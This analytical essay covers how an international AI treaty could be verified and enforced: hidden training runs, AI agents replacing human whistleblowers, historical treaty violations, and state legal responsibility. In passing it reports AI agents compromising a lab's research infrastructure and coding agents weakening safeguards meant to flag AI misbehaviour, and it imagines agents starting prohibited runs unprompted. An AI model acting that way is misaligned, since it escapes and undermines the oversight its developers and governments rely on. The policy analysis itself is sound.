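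More direct monitoring could narrow the gap. Devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips might reveal an undeclared job, though the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. In their example, chips communicate quickly within groups of 128, but each group has only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry the text that a finished model produces for its users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across many groups. One group alone would take 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. It could still pass the draft's 10^23 limit on further training in 23 days, so a strict treaty would need smaller groups or additional checks.

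Physical access also makes a hidden project easier to detect. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory and data-centre employees, question them and examine the hardware. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to leave a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison seems fair for a run that uses most of a data centre, but to find one that uses 1% of the chips, inspectors would have to understand a great many ordinary jobs well enough to spot the unusual one.

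A company has less reason to fear that its own government will pass its code to a foreign competitor, so a domestic regulator can ask to read the code instead of inferring what it does from power use. The regulator loses this advantage in a classified data centre if the agency that owns the centre also decides who may enter.

Even an honest operator can give inspectors a false account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The public account does not describe an unauthorised training run, but it shows that a leading laboratory can lose track of activity on its own machines.

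### Better methods

A project with 1,000 chips has a hundredth of the computing power of one with 100,000. But if the FLOP needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, in a little more than four years the smaller project could reproduce today's frontier models as quickly as the larger one could now. If the treaty's restrictions on research slowed the trend to threefold every two years, the smaller project would need more than eight years to reach that point.

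The hidden project would also have to learn about the improvements. It could read published research if countries outside the treaty kept publishing, or do its own, which would require more people and more chips for experiments. A project that made all its own advances would probably progress much more slowly than the whole field has.

Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can prevent violations of a fixed size forever. They see verification as a way to gain time to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. They also mention limits on chip production as a costly way to gain more time.

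### AI agents in place of witnesses

Published credits give some idea of how many people could report a frontier project today. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's on Gemini. The companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who build or maintain data centres.

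Suppose that each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation. This figure is invented.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 287 | 94% |
| 172 | 82% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 10 | 10% |

Real staff would not act independently, because a violator would choose loyal people and colleagues influence each other. Legal protection for insiders could raise the 1% considerably. But the table shows why a project that replaced most of its researchers with AI agents would be harder to discover.

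OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how much research its agents can already do alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

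The agents' 79% success rate on training-run checks matters most for secrecy, because people otherwise have to watch a training run around the clock, and they are potential witnesses. But the figures do not show that agents could carry out a prohibited project. If a project needed ten tasks in a row and agents had a 46% chance of completing each, they would complete all ten without help about once in 2,400 attempts. In practice a person would step in when an agent failed, so the rates are a poor guide to how many people the project would need. The Help Net Security article, which covers earlier figures from OpenAI, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention and that agents seldom did high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to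 AI development".

OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise since March may come from better delegation. Its staff also have the company's own models and tools and a large computing budget. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. A hidden project would probably have to use publicly available models. Those models are improving too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that the models' research abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

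In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount rather than lose their coding agents. Cutting 287 people by 40% leaves 172, which in the example above lowers the chance of a report only from 94% to 82%. To lower it to 26%, the project would have to cut 90% of its staff. The question was hypothetical and concerned lawful work, but the answers suggest that agents could not yet replace most of the potential witnesses in a project of GPT-4's size. A smaller project that repeated known methods would have fewer witnesses to begin with.

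Using agents can also create evidence. If a project rents them from an AI company, that company has records of what they did and could look for signs of prohibited work. The project could avoid this by running a model on its own machines, but that would take up some chips it could otherwise use for training.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers", agents that developers must train to refuse and report prohibited work. A violator could remove that training, but doing so might involve people who could talk. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of research, developers could probably make current systems refuse to break international agreements, but that this may become extremely difficult with more capable systems. EconoTimes notes that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two of the company's coding agents have already weakened safeguards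 meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes and staff interviews sooner than any other checks. Baker and colleagues expect the more reliable hardware methods to need substantial research, and AI agents may take over much of the staff's work before those methods are ready. If that happens, inspectors could pay more attention to the people whom agents can't yet replace, such as the technicians who install and repair the chips.

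## When leaders find out: stopping, tolerating, hiding or taking over a violation

If a technician, an auditor or a foreign government reports a hidden project, the head of government has four main options: stop the violation and disclose it to the other parties, stop it and keep quiet, tolerate it, or adopt it as state policy. Mikhail Gorbachev faced this choice in 1990 over the Soviet Union's illegal germ weapons. Leaders in West Germany, Pakistan and China faced versions of it when people in their countries helped foreign weapons programmes.

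### What each option costs

Leaders who disclose a violation can expect embarrassment at home and some penalty from abroad. If they stop it in secret, they may avoid both, but if someone reveals it, they will have to explain their silence as well as the violation. Either way, they lose the project's potential benefits and antagonise the agency or company behind it.

Tolerating the violation avoids that quarrel and preserves the capability, but leaves it outside the leaders' control. Taking over the project gives them control, but more officials have to know about it, and the leaders can no longer honestly call it unauthorised.

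These costs can be compared roughly as follows:

- Stop and disclose: D + C
- Stop and hide: q × H + C
- Let it continue: r × H − V

D is the leaders' loss, at home and abroad, from admitting the breach, and H is their loss if others expose a breach they hid. The chance of exposure is q if the project has stopped and r, which is higher, if it continues. C is the leaders' loss from confronting the people responsible, and V is the project's value to them. The numbers below are invented, and H = 100, q = 0.2 and C = 10 throughout.

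| Situation | D | V | r | Stop and disclose | Stop and hide | Let it continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh penalty for disclosure | 40 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | **30** | 40 |
| Mild penalty for disclosure | 15 | 10 | 0.5 | **25** | 30 | 40 |
| Mild penalty, valuable project | 15 | 30 | 0.5 | 25 | 30 | **20** |
| Mild penalty, valuable project, better detection | 15 | 30 | 0.8 | **25** | 30 | 50 |

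Leaders do better to disclose a violation than to stop it secretly only if D is below q × H, which is 20 here. If other parties punish an admitted breach as severely as a concealed one, leaders gain nothing by admitting it unless exposure is certain. Harsh penalties for disclosure can therefore lead them to hide violations.

Leaders who expect forgiveness have less reason to prevent violations. A dishonest government could let a laboratory finish a prohibited model, learn what it could from it and then confess. A mild penalty may also fail to encourage disclosure when the project is valuable. With V at 30 and r at 0.5, D would have to fall below 10 before disclosure became the option with the smallest loss.

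### The germ weapons that Gorbachev inherited

The Soviet germ weapons programme was an authorised violation from the start. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention a few months later and was in breach from the day the treaty entered into force in 1975.

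Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme with Leitenberg, doubts that the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, made the decision itself. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks the Politburo left the matter to the defence ministry and the General Staff, as it did with most military questions. But he also describes a top-secret 1971 edict that Brezhnev supported. On either account the leadership approved the programme, though it may not have known much about it.

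By the 1980s the Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. According to Leitenberg's slides (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2013), outsiders were told that the institutes did civilian work, and many employees were told that the work was defensive. At one virus institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was offensive. *Pravda* announced that the Biological Weapons Convention had entered into force but did not print the articles that contained the ban.

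The Politburo was discussing the programme by November 1986. Soviet leaders expected the chemical weapons ban then under negotiation to bring foreign inspectors. They chose to end part of the violation in secret and keep the rest, and set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the germ stockpiles and the machines that filled the bombs. The military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990, and advanced research never stopped.

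### The Foreign Ministry's proposal

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. Soviet officials expected questions and disagreed about how to answer them. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reconstructs the argument from papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member.

In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military germ laboratory. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a proposal to tell the West that the outbreak was under investigation and to exchange some information with the Americans. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, objected on 10 January. He denied that there had been any accident at the laboratory and argued that an exchange would contradict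 the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons.

A day later a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information. In the terms used above, D had grown over the years, because each Soviet denial had added another lie for a later leader to admit.

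On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent a memo about the programme to Gorbachev, who had requested it, and to Shevardnadze, the foreign minister. Zaikov admitted that by 1985 the defence ministry had developed 12 biological weapons "recipes" and the means to use them. But Leitenberg notes in his slides that the memo also contained disinformation and a claim that the Americans were doing the same. Hoffman calls the memo very selective and sees it as evidence that Soviet officials lied to their own president.

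The official reply to the protest came from Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw weapons production. According to CISSM, when Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, brought it to the Foreign Ministry, Deputy Minister Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true". The ministry, which had proposed a little openness in January, still passed the reply on.

Shevardnadze did the same in person. Two days after Zaikov's memo, Baker, the US secretary of state, gave him a short paper on the programme during a trip outside Moscow. Baker recalled Shevardnadze replying that he did not think it could be true but would check. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft a fuller answer. Shevardnadze's final talking points included the sentence "We have no biological weapons", an offer of visits to any site the Americans had named, and a mention of a possible law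 to punish people who broke the convention. Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs, adding that "lying is always unproductive".

### How much Gorbachev knew

Gorbachev was evasive with foreign leaders. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011) quotes him telling Margaret Thatcher in June 1990 that the Soviet Union had facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". When Baker raised the programme in March 1991, Gorbachev suggested it might all be fantasy.

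Leitenberg holds that Politburo documents prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme and denied it. His slides name Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and the head of the KGB as the only four people who "know everything". "Everything" seems too strong, since Leitenberg also says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev. He could have known that the programme was offensive and still been wrong about its size or how far the shutdown had gone.

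Hoffman is more cautious about the period before May 1990 but agrees that Gorbachev knew many of the details afterwards. He struggles to explain why a leader who cut so many other weapons did so little about these. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* (2009), Gorbachev's closest aide told Hoffman that the military had promised to shut the programme down and never did. Hoffman also suggests that Gorbachev may have thought the programme's managers too powerful to challenge, or feared that admitting to it would damage his image as a reformer. In his slides, Hoffman adds that Gorbachev may have wanted something in reserve against American missile defences.

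Each explanation implies a different kind of involvement by Gorbachev. If the generals broke a promise to stop, part of an approved programme had become an unauthorised violation. If he was afraid of them or of embarrassment, he tolerated work that he might have preferred to end. If he wanted a reserve, he had taken over his predecessors' policy. In every case he helped hide the programme, because he kept denying it after Zaikov had told him enough to know that the denials were false.

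The case is also a partial test of whether discretion encourages disclosure. British and American officials told Moscow that they wanted to settle the matter quietly, and they or their leaders raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. This should have made an honest answer less damaging abroad. But C was very high, because Gorbachev was facing food shortages and demands for independence from several republics, and he had come to rely on the hardliners he would have had to confront. The discretion also meant that lying carried little risk, because the two governments did not publish what they knew. Even in January 1993, a British minister told Parliament that there were no plans to publish the exchanges (Hansard, 1993).

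### Yeltsin's order

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, chose to stop the germ weapons programme and admit it existed. He asked a retired general, Anatoly Kuntsevich, for a report, and learned that the military had developed bombs and rocket warheads to carry germs. In April 1992 he ordered an end to the work and its funding. By August, American officials suspected that he did not fully control the programme and that officers were hiding parts of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow*.

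That month the British foreign secretary and the acting US secretary of state wrote privately to their Russian counterpart. *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993) quotes their concern that some of the work was continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, told Urban that his ministry did not really know what was happening inside Biopreparat. He said that its managers denied any such work when officials asked, and he asked what the ministry could do.

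Berdennikov also said publicly that the banned work had run from 1946 until March 1992 and that the presidential decree had ended it, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. The decree came in April, a month after he said the work ended. A spokesman for Russian counter-intelligence said in The Moscow Times that the money had stopped with the order and that nobody would find "a single altruist" willing to carry on for nothing. A local Green Party had looked into reports of a secret factory near St Petersburg and found no evidence of weapons work. The evidence that people disobeyed Yeltsin came largely from defectors and intelligence services, and outsiders could not check it.

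Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, concludes that Yeltsin's generals subverted him. Leitenberg, in his slides, calls Yeltsin either unserious from the start or completely incompetent. Yeltsin promised to dismiss Kuntsevich, as well as the head of Biopreparat and two other generals, but never did. Anyone in the programme deciding whether to obey could see that he did not punish people who disobeyed. Russia's three main military germ laboratories remained closed to foreigners, so outsiders could not establish whether or when their weapons work had ended.

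### Bonn and the Libyan gas factory

In the 1980s a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a poison gas factory at Rabta. No treaty yet banned making chemical weapons, though the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use. In January 1989 governments met in Paris to reaffirm the protocol and call for a wider ban, as *Proliferation Imhausen Rabta affair* (2018) describes. Imhausen broke West German law, which required a permit for such exports, according to JTA's *German Industrialist Charged on Poison Gas Export to Libya*.

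The evidence of what officials knew is unusually good because the West German government later gave parliament an account with dates. Senator Jesse Helms put a condensed version into the US Senate's record in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (Helms, 1989). He was a harsh critic of the West German government, but most of the entries come from its own files.

| Date | What happened |
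|---|---|
| April 1980 | The foreign intelligence service, the BND, reports that German experts are helping Libya to develop a chemical weapons plant |
| July 1984 | The embassy in Moscow names Imhausen in connection with a suspicious project that may be for Libya |
| June 1987 | An allied service reports that a factory near Rabta is almost finished |
| May 1988 | The US embassy in Bonn names Imhausen in a diplomatic note |
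| October 1988 | Chancellor Helmut Kohl receives his first briefing |

The headline of JTA's *W. Germany Confesses; Now Says It Knew of Gas Plant in 1980* slightly overstates what the government knew at the time. The reports from the early 1980s that gave a location pointed to a different site, and none mentioned Rabta before 1987. But officials had the company's name for more than four years before anyone briefed the chancellor. Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher reportedly did not hear of the American note for eight months.

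Helms thought that civil servants kept quiet because they knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. His chronology records no instruction to keep quiet, but officials who know what their superiors want rarely need one. The finance minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, gave another explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*. He said the early reports were too vague to justify legal action, and that the BND had "emphatically urged" the government not to investigate Imhausen publicly because this would expose its sources.

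That could also explain why Bonn said in early January 1989 that its investigation had not proved the company guilty (The New York Times, 1989), although Kohl had known of the suspicions since October. This still shielded Imhausen for a few more months. Bonn changed its position that winter, after the affair became front-page news in the United States. Imhausen's former head was sentenced to five years in prison, and a colleague on trial handed over a cheque for the 225,000-mark bonus he had earned, according to JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*.

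### A pardon in Pakistan and a possible arrest in China

A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. On 4 February 2004 he confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The authorities kept Khan under house arrest for five years and did not let foreign investigators question him.

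Pakistan has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty bound Khan's customers but not his own government. The evidence of what Pakistani leaders knew is mixed. Khan later withdrew his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment to North Korea, but he had an obvious motive to share the blame. Centrifuges are hard to remove from a guarded programme without some officer noticing, though that would not prove that a head of government approved. Musharraf closed down the sales and admitted that they had happened, but he shielded Khan from trial and from foreign questioning. Khan was a national hero, and a trial might have exposed whoever had helped him.

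The Chinese businessman Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, supplied Iran's missile programme with gyroscopes, special steel and graphite from 2006 until at least 2014, according to *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023). American prosecutors charged him, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. China's foreign ministry replied that the United States was applying its domestic law unilaterally, RFE/RL reported. China had no duty to enforce American sanctions, but from December 2006 the UN Security Council required every state to keep listed missile technology from Iran.

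China's government knew of the accusations. American officials had asked it to act around 2006, according to The Daily Beast's *Tehran's Chinese Missile Man*, and DW's *The world's most dangerous arms dealer* says that US presidents raised the case personally. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile* calls China complicit. Years of inaction after such requests are good evidence that China tolerated the sales, but they do not show that its leaders approved the sales or profited from them.

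China may eventually have stopped Li in secret. Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* cites a documentary suggesting that he went to prison in 2019, probably under a confidential deal with Washington. Krzyzaniak calls the evidence circumstantial, since it rests on a neighbour who said that Li was in jail and on the fact that American officials had stopped talking about him. Yet US prosecutors allege that one of Li's associates was arranging graphite sales to Iran until September 2022. If both accounts are right, jailing Li did not shut down his network. A secret punishment also does little to deter other suppliers, who may never hear of it.

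### A forbidden AI system that works

No government has yet had to make this choice about AI under a treaty, so what follows is inference. Suppose a country's leading AI company secretly trains a model above the treaty's limit, and the model is far better than any lawful one at finding weaknesses in computer networks. The company's executives then tell the head of government. The leaders now have a model that their military would value, and they did not have to order the violation to get it.

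Leaders would be more likely to adopt a violation if they found out about it late. If they stop a 73-day training run on day 30, they give up an unfinished model that may not be very useful, but by day 74 they would be giving up a working one. In the earlier table, raising V from 10 to 30 was enough to make continuing better for leaders than disclosure. Early detection would therefore make it easier for leaders to comply, as well as limiting what the violator achieves.

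A government could also keep the model secret more easily than a company could. It could use the model for espionage or to protect its own networks without telling the public, whereas a company selling access would attract attention. If ministries also relied on the company's lawful models, its executives could be as awkward to punish as Khan. The German cabinet that took over its navy's secret rearmament in the 1920s had similar reasons to continue the work under better management.

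Suspicion of the other side would push leaders in the same direction. Zaikov told Gorbachev that the Americans had their own germ programme, and KGB officers told Soviet scientists the same. An AI company's executives could tell a head of government that a rival country was already training such models, and the leader might have no quick way to check.

Leaders also have reasons to refuse. If they signed the treaty because they feared losing control of powerful AI, they might find a model that exceeded the limit more alarming than tempting, and V could be negative. Adopting the model would also give the company's executives a secret they could use against the government. A cautious leader might prefer to tolerate the model without asking about it, and accept intelligence reports that relied on it. That would preserve some deniability but leave the company in charge of the model.

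Even a government that agreed to stop the violation might copy the Soviet compromise of destroying the weapons and keeping the research. It could delete the model in front of foreign inspectors while the company kept the training data, the code and the team. Even if nobody had kept a copy of the model, the company could train it again in 73 days with the same chips.

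## What the state answers for in law, and how it can control its own firms and agencies

A government that catches one of its own agencies or companies running a prohibited project may still have to answer for it to the other parties to the treaty. Under international law, this depends mostly on who carried out the project and much less on whether the leaders knew. If an intelligence agency trained a prohibited model, the state has broken the treaty, even if the head of government had forbidden the training in writing. If a private company trained the model, the state has usually broken the treaty only if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the training.

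### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The rules of attribution come from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts elected by the United Nations General Assembly. States never turned its articles into a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them that December. But international courts treat several of the articles as customary law, which binds states even if they have signed no treaty.

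| Article | Who acts | When the state answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state organ, such as a ministry, an army unit, an intelligence agency or a provincial government | Whenever it acts in an official capacity |
| 7 | An organ that exceeds its powers or disobeys orders | Whenever it acts in an official capacity |
| 8 | A private person or company | When it acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
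| 11 | Anyone else | If, and to the extent that, the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own |

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its agencies' actions even when their leaders have forbidden them. Two Mexican officers demanded money from a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, took him to a barracks when he refused, and shot him. A French–Mexican commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their official position. Without such a rule, any government could disown a violation by producing an order that forbade it. The rule does not extend to purely private acts, such as an officer training a model at home for his own business. South Korea's claim that it had not known about its institute's experiments was no legal defence, because the state had the duty to report nuclear material.

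Private companies come under Article 8, and the threshold for control is high. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and helped choose their targets. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held the United States responsible for its own actions but not for the contras' abuses, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. Owning a company is not enough either, so Norway's ownership of Kongsberg would not by itself have made the company's sales to the Soviet Union an act of the Norwegian state.

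The standard example for Article 11 is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, because the militants were not acting for the state, but it held that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the militants became agents of the state.

A disobedient agency thus creates more legal trouble for its government than a disobedient company. This makes some sense, because a government appoints an agency's director and can cut its budget or abolish it, and foreigners can seldom tell whether an order not to cheat was sincere. But the difference could also affect how governments organise AI work. A state that turned its leading laboratory into a government agency would answer for everything the laboratory did in that role, while a state that kept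 it private would owe only reasonable care. Leaders who wanted a prohibited model could exploit this by funding a private laboratory and promising to buy the result, without giving an instruction. Such tacit approval might not be enough to attribute the laboratory's conduct to the state under the test from the Nicaragua case.

### The duty to take reasonable care

Those leaders would still have a problem, because a state has its own duties concerning what private people do on its territory. Lawyers call the standard for these duties "due diligence".

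The starting point is the general principle that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, which the International Court of Justice applied in *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines. According to UNEP's summary of the case, it inferred from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid them without the Albanian government's knowledge. Albania therefore had a duty to announce the minefield and warn the approaching ships. According to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), it did neither.

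The word "knowingly" limits the principle. The judges did not presume that Albania knew everything that happened on its territory, but they let Britain rely on indirect evidence, because a state can rarely collect proof inside another's borders. They did not have to decide which officials' knowledge counts as the state's. A provincial government is a state organ, so its knowledge may well count. If so, Beijing could not have pleaded ignorance of the CFC-11 that local inspectors found in Shandong in 2015.

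Without an AI treaty, the principle hardly applies to training, because training a large model does not by itself violate another state's rights. It could already apply if a government knew that a laboratory's AI agents were breaking into foreign networks and let them continue.

The law on deep-seabed mining goes further, because it requires states to act before they know of any violation. A company may mine the deep seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor must "ensure" that the company follows the rules. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained that the sponsor must "exercise best possible efforts" to make the company comply, but does not have to guarantee that it will. The chamber noted that the verbs in the French and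 Spanish versions convey diligence more clearly than "ensure" does.

The sponsor must adopt reasonably appropriate laws, regulations and administrative measures, and make the company's obligations enforceable. A contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may never see it. By analogy, a government that relied on voluntary agreements with its AI laboratories would not be doing enough to implement a treaty.

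The chamber also acknowledged a gap in liability. If a careful state sponsors a company that causes more damage than it can pay for, only the company owes the rest. The chamber rejected some governments' argument that the sponsor should cover the difference, and suggested a trust fund instead. A fund might work for a polluted stretch of seabed, but it is hard to imagine one large enough for the catastrophes that an AI treaty would aim to prevent.

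The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases in its advisory opinion of July 2025. Some governments had argued that they could not be held responsible for emissions by private companies. The court replied that it did not need to attribute the companies' conduct to the state, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. The state must have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must be vigilant in making them work. A University of Auckland commentary says that the opinion pays relatively little attention to private actors, but that this keeps the focus on governments. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that the court found a similar duty in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

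The court expects a state to take more care when harm is more likely or more serious, and when the state has greater resources. It also expects states to use readily available protective technology. If it applied the same standard to an AI treaty, the United States and China could hardly claim that they lacked the means to inspect their laboratories. Their duties would also grow as verification improved. Once chips could reliably sign a record of what they had run, a government that did not require this might be failing in its duty.

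Neither advisory opinion is binding, and both concern the environment, so a court could set a different standard for AI. Drafters who wanted certainty would have to write the required measures into the treaty.

### One training run, three violators

Within its first day, the 73-day run on 160 H100s passes 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors' approval. Suppose a minister hears of the run on day 30 and does nothing, and the government takes over the finished model on day 74.

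| Who trains the model | Before day 30 | Day 30 to day 73 | From day 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency, against orders | The state is in breach through its own conduct | The same breach continues | The same |
| A contractor under a ministry's direction | The state is in breach through its own conduct | The same breach continues | The same |
| An independent laboratory | The state is in breach only if its laws or enforcement were inadequate | The state is in breach because it knows and does not act | The state also answers for the run, to the extent that it adopts it |

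The agency's case is the simplest, because the state promised not to conduct such runs and one of its organs is conducting one. Even excellent internal controls would not change that, although the other parties might take them into account when deciding how to react.

The state is responsible for the contractor's training run if the ministry ordered it or controlled the work from day to day. If the ministry instead commissioned a lawful model and the contractor trained a much larger one, responsibility depends, under the International Law Commission's commentary, on whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. A state that gives a private company lawful instructions does not generally accept the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the work, it is responsible even when the contractor ignores a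 particular instruction.

Even if a government does everything right, the independent laboratory can still produce a prohibited model on its territory. The laboratory would then have broken domestic law, but nobody would have broken the treaty. If the government takes over the model, it may become responsible for the whole run, including the days before it knew. According to the Commission's commentary, there is good reason to give a clear and unqualified adoption retroactive effect.

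A state's liability also depends on how each duty is worded. ITLOS distinguished a sponsoring state's duty to ensure that a company complies from the state's own direct obligations, and allowed no exemption for a state that failed to meet the direct obligations. The draft requires states to report medium-sized runs in advance. A court that treated reporting as a direct obligation could find a state in breach as soon as an unreported run began, even if the government didn't know about the run.

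An AI agent might also start the run without anyone telling it to. The Commission wrote its articles for people and organisations, but *Treaty-Following AI* proposes reading them so that a state answers for the agents it deploys, at least those designed to refuse orders that would break a treaty. The proposal does not cover agents that private companies deploy. If a company's agent started the run, the natural question would be whether the state had required the company to keep its agents under control.

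A state can be responsible for a breach that causes no damage, so the other parties would not have to show that the model had harmed anyone. The state would owe compensation only for harm the breach caused.

### Making the state answer for every run

Governments can agree on stricter rules than these. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. An AI treaty could copy this and make each party answer for every prohibited run on its territory.

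Scher and colleagues seem to want a guarantee of this kind. The first article of their proposed treaty requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and they explain that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". But the word "prevent" may not create such a guarantee. In 2007 the ICJ interpreted the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to make every reasonable effort, which a state can fulfil even if genocide occurs. Drafters who want a guarantee will have to write it explicitly into the treaty.

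Requiring governments to guarantee their companies' compliance would remove the advantage of working through a nominally independent laboratory and give governments a strong reason to police them. But a government that had done its best would still be in breach as soon as it discovered a company's secret run. Because admitting the run would mean admitting a breach, the government would be more tempted to hide it. A reasonable compromise would require every party to halt such a run, report it and delete the model, whoever was at fault, and would base any penalty on how careful the government had been.

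### What treaties require of national law

States would have to do most of the enforcement under any of these rules. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but expected most rules on AI to depend on states. He also argued that industry self-restraint would not preserve bans on the most dangerous systems.

Existing weapons law differs in how precisely it tells states what to do at home.

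| Text | Duty concerning people and companies | Criminal law | International check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent banned activities under the state's jurisdiction or control | Not mentioned | No inspectorate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Prohibit people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids to states | Required, including for nationals abroad | States report their laws to an international organisation, which also inspects |
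| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | Adopt and enforce effective laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors | Laws must ban the activities; export controls need criminal or civil penalties | A committee reviews states' reports |
| Draft AI agreement | Prohibit and prevent banned development; permit no entity under the state's jurisdiction to exceed the training limits | Penalties for banned research | A technical body monitors chips and training |

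The biological convention leaves the most to each government. The United States did not pass a criminal law to implement it until 1990, 15 years after the convention took effect, so prosecutors had no such law to use against the CIA chemists who kept the shellfish toxin. In the summer of 1990, Soviet officials were still only suggesting that their country might pass one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much more specific and requires each state to set up a national authority that deals with the international organisation. But a legislature can weaken even a precise duty. The 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. An AI treaty could forbid such exceptions, or require states to submit their implementing laws before they gain any of its benefits.

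The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 less than three months after A. Q. Khan's televised confession. The resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the weapons treaties. It defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which on a literal reading includes a rogue official. A scientist who secretly sold weapons technology from a government laboratory could therefore be a non-state actor whom his government must stop under the resolution, even though his conduct would still count as the state's under Article 7.

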